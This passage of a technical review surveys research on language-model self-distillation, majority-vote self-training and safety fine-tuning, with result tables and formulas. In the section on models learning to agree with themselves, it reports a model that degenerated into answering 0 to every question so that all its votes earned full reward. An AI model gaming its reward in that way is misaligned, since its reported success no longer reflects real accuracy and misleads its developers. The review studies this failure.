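*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) included that missing control. It used six versions of the reference text for each of 5,319 problems, ranging from the bare answer to a full reasoning trace averaging 4,916 tokens. Thinking mode was on for the teacher, off for the student during training, and on for the final test. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B scored about 80.2% on 384 test problems. The table shows the gains after 100 steps.

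| Text in the teacher's prompt | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.80 (0.20 to 3.47) |
| Answer to a different problem | 1.67 (0.07 to 3.32) |
| Right answer only | 2.41 (0.86 to 3.99) |
| Key steps | 2.80 (0.72 to 4.88) |
| Polished solution | 3.10 (1.54 to 4.73) |
| Full reasoning trace | 2.38 (0.91 to 3.86) |

More than half of the best gain occurred with no text at all. The polished solution added 1.30 points, but this was no longer statistically significant after Zhang and colleagues corrected for comparing six kinds of text. The gains were largest on problems that the untrained model never solved in four attempts with thinking mode off but solved 62% of the time with it on. This again suggests that the training mostly made an existing ability easier to use.

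Zhang and colleagues also replaced the polished solution with one of similar length for another problem. Accuracy fell by 1.95 points, to about the level reached with no text. Replacing the key steps in the same way lowered accuracy by 2.15 points. Both differences were statistically significant, but each comes from a single training run. In SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family, the full trace added 2.0 points after 50 training steps. By step 100, all the SmolLM3 students had fallen below the untrained model.

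Tian and colleagues asked how much of a solution the teacher should see. A large model turned each reference solution, which averaged 657 tokens, into three kinds of short hint that left out the answer. For the earlier problem of factoring 8,633, a strategy hint might be "difference of squares", a framing hint might describe the task as finding hidden structure in a number, and a category hint might be "number theory, factors of an integer". These hints averaged 39, 25 and 18 tokens, respectively. The accuracy figures are averages over the three contests, using the best checkpoint for each.

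| Model | Untrained | Full solution | Strategy | Framing | Category | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.9 | 43.9 | 40.8 | 42.8 | 43.6 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.3 | 63.4 | 64.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.1 | 66.7 | 68.2 | 66.9 | 67.2 | 66.8 |

For the two larger models, a short hint did slightly better than the full solution. When Tian and colleagues repeated the comparison of solutions, framings and categories with three training seeds, the short hints stayed ahead on average for both models, usually by about a point or less. The full solution changed the teacher's probabilities most at every model size, but it was not the best text for the larger students.

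These differences are small compared with the gain from training itself. An 18-token label contains very little information about how to solve a problem, so the students probably gained little from its content. The main comparison does not include a student whose teacher saw only the problem, so it cannot show how much even the best hint added.

### Which findings fit together

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the loss. In *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, students trained with a cap of one ten-millionth moved away from their teachers. Ichihara and colleagues used similarly tiny caps for their 4B and 8B models, so those students probably moved away too. If so, the solution's content would matter little, because even an unrelated solution makes the teacher hesitate less, and moving away from that teacher makes the student hesitate more. Kara and Ersoy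 used no cap, so the teacher's preferences shaped what their student learned, and a critique that marked the right places could help. A student might therefore still learn from the right solution under an ordinary loss, even though unrelated solutions work under a tiny cap.

How the students rank also depends on how they are tested. Zhang and colleagues found that their ranking changed when thinking mode was off. In that setting, the Qwen student trained with no reference text beat the one trained with full traces by 10.8 points, partly because it wrote longer answers. When they graded only the first 4,096 tokens, the order reversed. Ichihara and colleagues tested their 4B and 8B models with thinking mode off, which favors a text that leads to longer answers, whether or not the student learns any mathematics from it.

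The effect sizes are also compatible. Bringing out long reasoning in a mode that lacks it can add more than 40 points, while choosing better text added one to five points in the experiments where the student learned from a thinking teacher. On this evidence, the student mainly learns how to reason, and the content of the text makes a smaller difference that depends on the model and the form of the text.

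Ichihara and colleagues found that another problem's solution worked as well as the right one with Qwen3-1.7B, a thinking teacher and a cap of 0.05, while Zhang and colleagues found it about two points worse in a similar setup. Both results rest on single training runs, and a two-point difference is small enough that either could be due to chance. Repeating both comparisons with several seeds on the same test problems would help resolve the disagreement.

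All of these experiments used mathematics problems, and most used Qwen3 models that already knew the methods required. They provide little evidence about text that contains facts the model has never seen, such as the documents in GATES, where better reasoning could not supply those facts.

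## Training without an answer key, and how errors are reinforced

Some of the students in the previous section improved even though their teachers were given wrong or irrelevant solutions. It might therefore be possible to train a model on problems that nobody has solved, using its own judgments of its answers. But the model may mark some wrong answers as correct, and training would then reinforce those errors.

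### Majority votes as labels

Majority vote is one way to choose among a model's answers without an answer key. The model attempts a question several times, and a program takes the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) used this method to improve accuracy at test time and suggested training on the results.

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, trained Google's PaLM-540B on its own solutions without an answer key. The model saw a few worked examples and wrote 32 solutions to each question. In one question, a family orders a $10 appetizer and four $20 main courses, then tips 20%. Two of the three solutions printed in the paper reach $108, while the third leaves out the appetizer and gets $96. The researchers kept the solutions that reached the majority answer, without checking whether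 that answer was right, and fine-tuned the model on them.

| Test | One attempt, before | Vote, before | One attempt, after | Vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 56.5 | 74.4 | 73.5 | 82.1 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 70.6 | 78.2 | 76.2 | 83.0 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 86.4 | 90.0 | 93.0 | 94.4 |
| Logical inference (ANLI-A3) | 60.6 | 63.4 | 67.3 | 67.9 |

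After training, a single attempt was about as accurate as a majority vote had been before, or better. The model also improved on six tests it had not been trained on. The method worked because agreement was a good guide to accuracy. On GSM8K's training questions, a wrong majority answer usually had few votes. UL2, a smaller public model, gained much less, with its single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K rising from 5.4% to 6.1%.

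In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had correct answers to their questions but very few worked solutions. They prompted a model, GPT-J, with ten worked examples, and it wrote reasoning for each question. A program discarded any reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. For the questions the model got wrong, they added the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then fine-tuned the original model on all the reasoning that reached a correct answer, with the hints removed, and used the fine-tuned model to write the next round of reasoning.

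On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, STaR reached 72.5%. Fine-tuning on the answers alone reached 60.0%, and a fine-tuned GPT-3 model thirty times larger reached 73.0%. Without the hints, STaR reached 68.8%, because the model learned nothing from questions it never got right.

Filtering with an answer key can still let bad reasoning through. Suppose a model can work out 40% of the answers and guesses the rest. With five options, it guesses correctly on another 12% of questions, so 23% of the reasoning that is kept ends in a lucky guess. With two options, the share is 43%. Zelikman and colleagues name this as a limitation, and *EpiCaR* (2026) adds that training of this kind often makes a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy. Filtering by majority vote can also keep reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, which an answer key would always exclude.

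### The arithmetic of voting

Take a question with two possible answers, and let p be the chance that any one attempt is right. With nine independent attempts, the majority is right if at least five are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(9, k) p^k (1 − p)^(9 − k), summed over k = 5 to 9

For p = 0.6, the five terms are 0.251, 0.251, 0.161, 0.060 and 0.010, which total about 73%. For p = 0.4, the total is about 27%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general formula, under which the majority becomes almost certain to be right as votes are added if p is above one half. But p varies from question to question. A model that is right 60% of the time on average may be right 95% of the time on some questions and 10% on others, and voting lowers its accuracy on the hard ones.

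Suppose half of the training questions have p = 0.6 and half have p = 0.4, and that after each round of training, the model gives each answer with the same probability that the answer had of winning the vote. All figures are percentages.

| Rounds of training | Accuracy on questions that start at 60% | Accuracy on questions that start at 40% | Average accuracy | Probability of the model's preferred answer |
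|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| 1 | 73 | 27 | 50 | 73 |
| 2 | 94 | 6 | 50 | 94 |
| 3 | over 99.9 | under 0.1 | 50 | over 99.9 |

The model becomes almost certain of every answer and is still wrong half the time. If 70% of the questions started at p = 0.6 and the rest at 0.4, average accuracy would rise from 54% towards 70%, the share of questions on which the right answer was already the model's most likely one. Accuracy could exceed 70% only if what the model learns on some questions carried over to others. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that when reinforcement learning rewards agreement with the majority, the probability of the model's most likely answer similarly converges to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

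Voting works better when there are many possible answers, because the right one can win with less than half the votes. If the right answer comes up 30% of the time and seven wrong ones come up 10% of the time each, the right answer will usually win. Voting therefore suits mathematics problems with numerical answers, unless many attempts make the same mistake. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting hurts small models on most hard science problems.

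### The gap between checking and answering

Voting is one way for a model to check its work. It can also grade each answer or compare answers in pairs. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define a quantity that applies to all of these methods. Let J(f) be the average accuracy of model f, and let f[w] be the same model after a checker has reweighted its answers, for instance by discarding those it rejects. The generation–verification gap is

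gap = J(f[w]) − J(f)

Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, and its checker approves 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker approves 40 right and 20 wrong, so accuracy among the approved answers is 67%, a gap of 17 points over the model's overall accuracy. If the checker approved 80% of both kinds, the gap would be zero, and training on the approved answers would not teach the model which answers are right. The even mix of questions in the table above also has a gap of zero, because voting raises accuracy on one half of the questions as much as it lowers it on the other.

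A model can therefore be accurate and still gain little from checking its own answers. Qwen2-72B answered 41% of trivia questions correctly, and filtering the answers with its own checks changed accuracy by less than a third of a percentage point. Recognising the right answer to a trivia question takes the same knowledge as producing it.

On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, only the largest models benefited from checking their own answers, even though checking a completed grid is far easier than filling one in. Qwen2-72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, while about 26% of the answers it approved were right. The 7B model's approved answers were no more accurate than its answers overall. Song and colleagues suggest that most models had seen many examples of mathematics being checked in training but few of sudoku, so the smaller ones could not apply the rules reliably.

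The gap also shrinks during training. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen1.5 models on their own approved answers to GSM8K questions, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at every size from 7B to 72B. The models became more accurate on a single attempt, but less likely than before to find the right answer at least once in many attempts.

Training on majority votes can eliminate correct answers that are rare. By the voting formula, a right answer that comes up in 10% of attempts wins a majority of nine votes only about once in 1,100 tries. Before training, 64 attempts would almost certainly include that answer, but after training on the majority's answer, the model may never produce it again, and later votes could not recover it.

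### Models that learn to agree with themselves

In long training runs, a model rewarded for agreeing with itself can learn to give an answer that is easy to agree on but has nothing to do with the question. The arithmetic above doesn't account for this. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the reward from majority votes suddenly jumped late in training, while accuracy on held-out questions collapsed.

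*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives examples from a model in this state. After 846 steps of training on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that preparing a sugar solution required 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel, after deriving the right formula. All its attempts gave 0, so they all earned the full reward.

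A model's answers agree more often as it improves, but also when it repeats its mistakes more consistently. To separate the two effects, *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 problems, once with the true answers and once with voted ones. Agreement rose much faster with the voted answers, so part of that rise came from repeated mistakes.

Several methods try to prevent the collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that accuracy fell sharply in all three models trained on majority votes, but stayed stable with a method that also used rephrased versions of each question. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a safeguard that detects when correct answers are disappearing from the votes and intervenes before a wrong majority takes hold. It also points out that the reward in such methods still depends on the model's own answers.

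A wrong majority vote does less damage when the model's mistakes vary. Suppose three of eight attempts share a wrong answer, four each give a different wrong answer, and one is right. The vote rewards the three and penalises the right attempt, but it correctly penalises the other four. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that rewards from majority votes track those from a verifier.

### Self-distillation from the majority's solution

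A vote can also supply the text in a self-teacher's prompt. *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* does this with a method called U-OPSD, which replaces OPSD's verified solution with one the model wrote itself.

1. The student attempts a problem eight times, writing up to 4,096 tokens each time.
2. If at least half of the attempts give the same answer, the longest of these becomes the reference solution. Otherwise, the method skips the problem.
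3. The teacher, a frozen copy of the model, sees this solution and scores one or more of the attempts that gave a different answer.
4. Training moves the student towards the teacher's probabilities on those attempts, using capped forward KL.

If all the completed attempts at a problem agree, the method skips it because there is nothing to correct. Training therefore concentrates on problems where the model gives one answer clearly more often than any other, but not every time.

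The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on five mathematics tests. The vote-reward method is TTRL, which gives GRPO's reward to attempts that match the majority answer.

| Training | 4B, thinking off | 8B, thinking off | 4B, thinking on | 8B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 43.6 | 74.9 | 76.1 |
| GRPO with an answer key | 45.9 | 45.4 | 76.4 | 76.9 |
| OPSD with reference solutions | 46.3 | 52.0 | 76.2 | 78.0 |
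| Vote rewards (TTRL) | 41.8 | 43.5 | 75.8 | 77.0 |
| U-OPSD | 49.5 | 54.3 | 77.1 | 78.0 |

U-OPSD did better than the same vote used as a reward, and at least as well as the methods that had correct answers, but its lead over those methods is uncertain. Each score comes from the best checkpoint of a single run. In the paper's further tests, the 8B model scored 57.1% with apparently the same settings, which differs from its main result by more than U-OPSD's lead over OPSD. The GRPO baseline is also weak. It reached only 30.6% on AIME 2024 with the 8B model and thinking off, while GRPO reached 70.2% with the same model and mode in *Rebellious Student*.

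The good results may not depend on the quality of the votes. Ichihara and colleagues, who also used a capped loss, roughly doubled Qwen3-8B's average score on three contests using solutions that belonged to other problems. U-OPSD raised the average on the same contests by about half, from 21.5% to 33.0%. The settings differed, but if irrelevant solutions can produce a gain this large, a gain from self-written solutions is weak evidence that the model labelled its problems well.

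U-OPSD also depended heavily on the choice of loss. With the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of forward KL, the 8B model scored 43.3%, no better than before training. With reverse KL, it began to repeat itself until it ran out of tokens. The votes' contribution could be tested directly by showing the teacher the model's agreed solution to a different problem.

In one experiment, accuracy was 58.6% when the method required 30% of attempts to agree, 57.1% at 50% and 44.4% at 90%. The drop at 90% is weak evidence that strict voting is harmful, because the model had probably hardly trained at all. With eight attempts, 90% agreement means that all eight must agree, which leaves no disagreeing attempt to train on, and the resulting accuracy is close to the untrained model's 43.6%.

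### When the majority is wrong

In a sample of 64 training problems, 60 passed U-OPSD's vote, but eight of those had a majority answer that did not match the answer key. On such problems, the method can reinforce errors. If five attempts share a wrong answer and one is right, the teacher is given a wrong solution and may "correct" the right attempt. The experiments did not measure how training changes as more of the votes are wrong.

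With a verifier, the same attempts would train the model toward the correct answer as long as one of them reached it, however many others agreed on a wrong one. In *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Tan and Hong (2026) give the teacher the shortest correct attempt and have it correct the beginning of the longest wrong one, alongside ordinary GRPO. On three contests, the 8B model averaged 65.6%, compared with 64.0% for GRPO and 64.8% for OPSD. But at 1.7B, this method reached only 38.3%, compared with 43.4% for OPSD, so the small model's own correct solutions worked less well than the supplied ones.

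Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Consensus and Disagreement*, try to limit the damage without a verifier. The model attempts each problem ten times, and the teacher sees a solution that reached the most common answer. Unlike in U-OPSD, the student then makes a new attempt, and the teacher scores that. A second loss makes one of the minority attempts less likely. For each token in that attempt, let ℓ be the logarithm of its probability under the student divided by its probability under the original model. The loss is

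ln(1 + e^(βℓ)) − ln 2, with β = 0.1

Guo and colleagues intend this loss to stop minority answers from becoming more likely than they were at the start. It also pushes them below their starting likelihood, because its gradient is still positive when ℓ is zero or negative. Even after a token has become 20,000 times less likely, the push is about half as strong as at the start. If the minority was right, the loss makes a correct answer rarer, though the researchers limit this risk by giving the loss a small weight.

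They tested the method with and without the second loss on five mathematics contests. The figures are average accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Untrained | OPSD with reference solutions | Vote rewards (TTRL) | Majority solution only | With minority penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.7 | 35.8 | 31.4 | 34.4 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.0 | 54.8 | 52.7 | 53.7 | 54.6 |

The full method matched OPSD without using any correct answers. The penalty's contribution is less clear, because the paper also reports 35.3% for the 1.7B model without the penalty, which would halve its benefit.

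To test the effect of wrong majorities, Guo and colleagues used an answer key to remove every problem on which the majority was wrong. This hardly changed the final averages, which went from 53.7% to 53.9% at 4B and from 35.3% to 35.2% at 1.7B, but it did change the course of training. On one contest, accuracy rose early and then fell steeply without the filter, but stayed steady with it. The minority penalty made the fall more gradual but did not prevent it.

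Taking more votes helped little. With five, ten and twenty attempts per problem, the 1.7B model averaged 35.1%, 35.3% and 35.4%. Extra votes identify the model's most common answer more reliably, but they cannot correct a mistake it makes most of the time.

### Choosing questions without labels

Another way to avoid reinforcing a model's mistakes is to train it only on questions it probably answers correctly. Chen and Li (2026), in *Neuron-Aware Data Selection for Annotation-Free LLM Self-Distillation*, look for such questions by counting how many different neurons contribute strongly to the words in the model's answer. In four sciences, answers that involved more neurons were more likely to be wrong.

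They therefore trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 on the 20% of questions that activated the fewest neurons. The teacher's prompt contained ten other questions with the model's own answers, chosen because they activated similar neurons. The student learned to match this teacher without having the examples in its own prompt.

Accuracy rose by 2.9 points in physics and 2.3 in materials science but did not change in biology or chemistry. The selection may have limited the gains, because the model already answered 92% to 99% of the chosen questions correctly and had few mistakes left to fix. Training on the fifth of examples with the most active neurons also produced reasonable gains in some subjects, although the answers were noisier. Examples chosen at random from the same subject did about as well as the matched ones in biology and materials science, but worse in physics and chemistry.

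The largest gain was on a task outside the sciences, judging the quality of feedback on students' work, where accuracy rose from 65.0% to 72.2%. The model trained on this task also improved by an average of 1.3 points on the other subjects. Fine-tuning on majority answers, as Huang and colleagues did, raised accuracy by 2.0 points on the feedback task but lowered it by 15.8 on the others. Self-distillation also kept the model's confidence closer to its accuracy than reinforcement learning on votes did. Chen and Li attribute this to the teacher's probabilities, which can pass on some of its uncertainty, whereas in a vote the winning answer is just counted as correct.

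### Conditions for improvement

Song and colleagues show that one round of self-training raises accuracy by at least the gap minus the error in training:

J(new model) − J(old model) ≥ gap − ε

where ε is the largest difference in accuracy between the new model and the filtered answers it was trained to imitate. A positive gap requires the model's attempts at a question to differ in quality, so questions it always or never gets right are useless. The checker must also approve right answers more often than wrong ones. For a majority vote, this means that the right answer must be the most common one on enough questions to outweigh those where it is not. A program must also be able to tell whether two answers are the same, so voting does not extend directly to essays, or to safety examples that a model writes for itself.

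Combining checks helps most when they make mistakes on different answers. When Song and colleagues had Qwen2-1.5B check answers in two ways, the gaps were 5.3 and 2.8 points. Keeping only the answers that passed both checks raised the gap to 7.7. But both checks use the same weights, so the limits of sharpening described earlier still apply. Training beyond a few rounds therefore needs something new, such as harder questions, documents or test results.

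The developer also has to stop training in time, which is difficult without any correct answers. The U-OPSD scores come from checkpoints chosen by their accuracy on the tests, so choosing when to stop still required an answer key. A modest set of labelled problems, kept out of training, would serve the same purpose. Without one, a developer could mistake a collapse for progress, because agreement keeps rising as accuracy falls.

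## Comparison with distillation from a separate teacher

A developer with access to a stronger model can use it as the teacher or use the student as its own teacher. Few studies compare the two directly, and the comparison is rarely even because the external teacher is usually larger, while the self-teacher usually has extra information in its prompt.

### Whether a teacher's signal points towards success

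In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) compared teachers without training any students. At many points in a student's attempts, they measured whether moving the student towards the teacher would make a correct answer more likely.

To do this, they let the student finish the attempt many times from each plausible next token a, and recorded the share of successes, s(a). The student's chance of success at that point is s̄ = Σ p(a) s(a), and the logit changes that raise it fastest are

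p(a) [s(a) − s̄]

They used cosine similarity to compare these ideal changes with the ones reverse KL would make. A score of 1 means the two point in the same direction, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposed. Here is the earlier example with invented success rates.

| Next token | Student p | Teacher q | Success rate after it | Ideal change | Change under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
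| pattern | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | +0.096 | +0.36 |
| formula | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.040 | −0.29 |
| shortcut | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.056 | −0.07 |

The score is 0.91, so this teacher helps. If "formula" led to success 80% of the time and "pattern" 40%, the same teacher would score −0.68. The teacher's probabilities are the same in both cases, so the method needs many completions to tell them apart, between 45,000 and 200,000 per question in addition to 200 initial attempts.

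Eight teachers scored the same attempts by two small Qwen3 students. The questions came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The table shows average scores for seven of the teachers.

| Teacher | 0.6B student, BoolQ | 0.6B, MMLU | 1.7B, BoolQ | 1.7B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self, with a correct solution | 0.047 | 0.040 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
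| Self, with a correct solution by a 32B model | 0.047 | 0.052 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| Self, with a summary of a correct solution | 0.041 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.036 |
| Self, with one correct and one wrong solution | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.040 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.018 | 0.011 | 0.053 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.017 |

For the 0.6B student, self-teachers that saw only a correct solution scored at least two to three times as high as the external teachers. Armandpour and colleagues suggest that a larger model reasons too differently for so small a student to follow, while a correct solution nudges the student in a direction it can follow. The score would reflect this because the student finishes every attempt, so a clever step doesn't raise the score if the student cannot carry it through. The 1.7B student is closer to the 8B model in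 ability and may be able to use more of what that model knows. The researchers did not test this explanation separately.

The 8B teacher barely beats the best self-teacher on BoolQ, scoring 0.053 to 0.050, with margins of error of about 0.03 on both scores. When the researchers gave more weight to points where the choice of token mattered most, the self-teacher scored higher, 0.088 to 0.072.

The teachers differed in both size and information. The self-teachers saw a solution, while the external teachers saw only the question, so the scores don't show how much the solution helped and how much sharing the student's weights did. The 32B model also wrote the summaries. Nobody trained a student, so a higher score is only indirect evidence of better teaching.

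Both kinds of teacher gave better guidance on failed attempts. For the 0.6B student on BoolQ, the average score was 0.044 on incorrect attempts and 0.011 on correct ones. This supports Li and colleagues' decision to send only failed attempts to the self-teacher.

### How much of the gain needs a teacher

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, trained students with each kind of teacher. They started from Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off and averaged its accuracy over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

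| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6 |
| GRPO with an answer key | 24.8 |
| External teacher (Qwen3-4B-Instruct) | 22.2 |
| Self-teacher with hints such as reference answers | 23.6 |
| No teacher (the method described below) | 35.8 |
| None, but tested with thinking mode on | 35.2 |

The two teachers produced about equal results. The external teacher was more than twice the student's size, while the self-teacher had hints and used thinking mode, without which it brought little benefit. Ding and Zhang do not report the self-teacher's training time, so the compute comparison is incomplete.

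They also asked how much of the external teacher's benefit came from its knowledge. For each of 500 questions, they took one correct and one incorrect attempt by the student and looked at the teacher's score for the final answer. They called a score noisy if it discouraged a correct answer or encouraged a wrong one. The 4B teacher's scores were noisy 30.6% of the time. A 235B teacher's scores were noisy 50.6% of the time, because it discouraged nearly every answer, right or wrong. Yet students reached similar accuracy whether they trained on all attempts, only those with noisy scores, or only those without them.

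This measure of noise covers only the final answer. A teacher reading flawed working may correctly predict the wrong answer that follows from it, and its guidance on the earlier steps could still be sound.

The more direct test replaced the teacher with a fixed score. The student received −0.5 on the 20% of its tokens that it had given the lowest probabilities, and no score on the rest. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose about as much as with the 4B teacher. When the score was +0.2 instead, its answers shrank to almost nothing within 40 steps.

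If the student in the table above writes "shortcut", a score of −0.5 lowers that word's logit by 0.4 and raises the logits of "formula" by 0.25 and "pattern" by 0.15. This moves the student mainly towards "formula", which it already prefers, whereas the teacher would have moved it towards "pattern". The effect depends on applying the penalty only to unlikely tokens, because the changes would cancel out on average if every token received it.

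The teacher-free method in the table refines this idea. Its penalty runs from −0.5 to −1 and is largest where the student is most uncertain, which is often where it might write "wait" or "but". When the researchers excluded points where such words were among the student's five most likely choices, most of the gain disappeared.

With thinking mode off, the trained student did about as well as the untrained model with it on. As with the reversed teachers described earlier, training seems mainly to have restored long reasoning. It may do a little more, because Olmo3-7B-Think, which always reasons at length, improved from 58.5% to 64.0% on the same contests.

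So a 4B teacher may add little when the student has a better mode it is not using. But an external teacher can still help a student that already reasons at length. In the Qwen team's experiment, on-policy distillation greatly improved such a student.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

A teacher can be useful even if it is worse than its student. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used a 1.5B teacher that had reached 51.3% on AIME 2024 through reinforcement learning, and a 7B student that already scored 56.7%. However, ordinary on-policy distillation lowered the student's score to about 50%.

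They then had the student learn only what reinforcement learning had changed in the teacher. Let t₀ be the teacher's distribution before that training, t₁ its distribution afterwards, and p₀ the student's original distribution. The method moves the student towards

r(a) ∝ p₀(a) × [t₁(a) / t₀(a)]^(1/α)

where α controls how closely the student stays to its starting point. Suppose a model can either check its work or answer at once. Reinforcement learning has raised the teacher's probability of checking from 0.1 to 0.3, while the student's is already 0.6. Imitation would lower the student's to 0.3. With α = 1, the formula raises it to 0.85.

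This brought the 7B student to 63.1%. With the same teacher, Qwen3-4B rose from 72.5% to 77.6% and Qwen3-1.7B from 48.3% to 58.3%. On 32 A100 processors, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 160 hours for a 1.5B model and 320 hours for the 7B model. The transfer added about four hours on eight processors. Feng and colleagues found that training the smaller model and then transferring to the 7B model also gave higher accuracy than the same number of reinforcement learning steps directly on the 7B model.

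They did not include a self-teacher. As with the specialist teachers described earlier, the student's gains came originally from a verifier's marks. However, the method is sensitive to its settings. Training on the first 2,000 tokens of each attempt worked better than training on 6,000, perhaps because the comparison between t₁ and t₀ becomes unreliable late in a long answer.

### ThinkSafe: training on self-written refusals

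Self-teaching should work better for safety than for mathematics, because many models can already recognise a harmful request. Training a model to reason at length can weaken its earlier safety training, and restoring its safety can then weaken its reasoning. Researchers call this second loss the safety tax.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, had models write their own safety training data:

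1. For a harmful request, put an instruction in front of it, such as "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." A frozen copy of the model then writes its reasoning and a refusal.
2. For a harmless request, let the model answer normally.
3. Discard responses that Llama-Guard-3, a separate safety classifier, judges unsafe.
4. Remove the instruction and fine-tune the model on what is left.

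Their argument for this concerns distance from the model's own distribution. For a given request, let p be the model's distribution over whole responses, α the probability that a response passes the safety filter, and p⁺ the model's distribution over passing responses only. Then for any training target r made up of passing responses,

D(r ‖ p) = −ln α + D(r ‖ p⁺)

The −ln α term is unavoidable if the model is to become safe. The other term is zero only when the target is the model's own mix of safe responses.

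Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 80% of the time, refuses politely 15% of the time and refuses bluntly 5% of the time. Among its refusals, 75% are polite and 25% are blunt. A teacher that always refuses with this same mix is at a distance of 1.61 nats from the original model. If the instruction shifts the mix to 60% polite and 40% blunt, the distance is 1.66 nats. An external teacher that always refuses bluntly is at a distance of 3.00 nats.

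The instruction is necessary because the model so rarely refuses without it. Lee and colleagues tried leaving it out and keeping only requests for which all five of the model's responses were safe. In the example, that would happen about once in 3,000 tries, so the requests they kept are mostly ones the model already handles well. Training Qwen3-8B this way made it slightly less safe than before.

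In theory, ThinkSafe has an advantage only if its instruction shifts the refusals less than an external teacher would, which is not guaranteed. Even a target closer to the model's own outputs may not preserve reasoning, so that has to be measured. The first figure in each table cell averages the harmful-response rates and the rate of refusing harmless requests, so lower is better. The second is average accuracy on four reasoning tests. SafeChain and STAR-1 are datasets of safe reasoning written by much larger models.

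| Model | Before | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2 / 45.0 | 45.3 / 39.9 | 41.9 / 41.7 | 29.7 / 44.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.3 / 64.9 | 37.6 / 60.9 | 25.6 / 65.0 | 17.4 / 64.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6 / 74.5 | 31.6 / 73.9 | 20.4 / 74.6 | 5.1 / 77.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6 / 76.1 | 29.4 / 78.7 | 15.4 / 78.6 | 4.5 / 78.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 50.2 / 53.8 | 45.8 / 53.5 | 47.7 / 52.2 | 42.2 / 57.3 |
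| R1-Distill-8B | 39.1 / 67.7 | 33.7 / 64.1 | 13.6 / 64.5 | 19.1 / 67.6 |

ThinkSafe was the safest method on every model except R1-Distill-8B, where STAR-1 was safer but weakened reasoning somewhat. ThinkSafe and SafeChain used the same requests, but STAR-1 used its own set of only 1,000 examples, and the baselines kept their original training settings. Llama-Guard-3 both filtered ThinkSafe's data and scored harmfulness in the tests, which may have favoured ThinkSafe.

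A smaller experiment matched the conditions more closely. Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-1.5B each wrote safety data with the same instruction, and each then trained on the other's data. Qwen's reasoning accuracy fell by 22.6 points, which would leave it at about 42%. That is well below R1-Distill's 54%, so imitating a weaker reasoner cannot fully explain the loss. A mismatch in style is the more likely cause, though this is only one pair of models.

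### Correcting the student's own answers

ThinkSafe is off-policy, since the student trains on a fixed set of responses. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, had the student answer each request itself. The teacher, a frozen copy of the student with a safety prompt, then gave its probabilities at every token of the answer. For harmless requests, the teacher's prompt encouraged helpfulness instead.

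The method depends on finding a safety prompt that changes the teacher's behaviour. Fu and colleagues wrote 30 candidates and measured each one's "teacher flip rate", the share of harmful requests for which the prompt turned the frozen model's unsafe answer into a safe one. If a model answers 60 of 100 harmful requests unsafely and a prompt makes 45 of those answers safe, the rate is 45%. Developers can measure this before training. In a test of three prompts with rates from 9% to 78%, a higher rate led to a safer student in all three models.

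The first number in each cell below is a safety score out of 100 that penalizes both harmful answers and needless refusals. The second is average accuracy on five tests of reasoning and programming.

| Model | Before | External teacher (SafeChain) | ThinkSafe | On-policy with a selected prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.8 / 51.7 | 71.0 / 39.1 | 82.7 / 44.3 | 88.2 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.4 / 71.4 | 75.2 / 66.3 | 89.9 / 67.8 | 92.9 / 72.0 |
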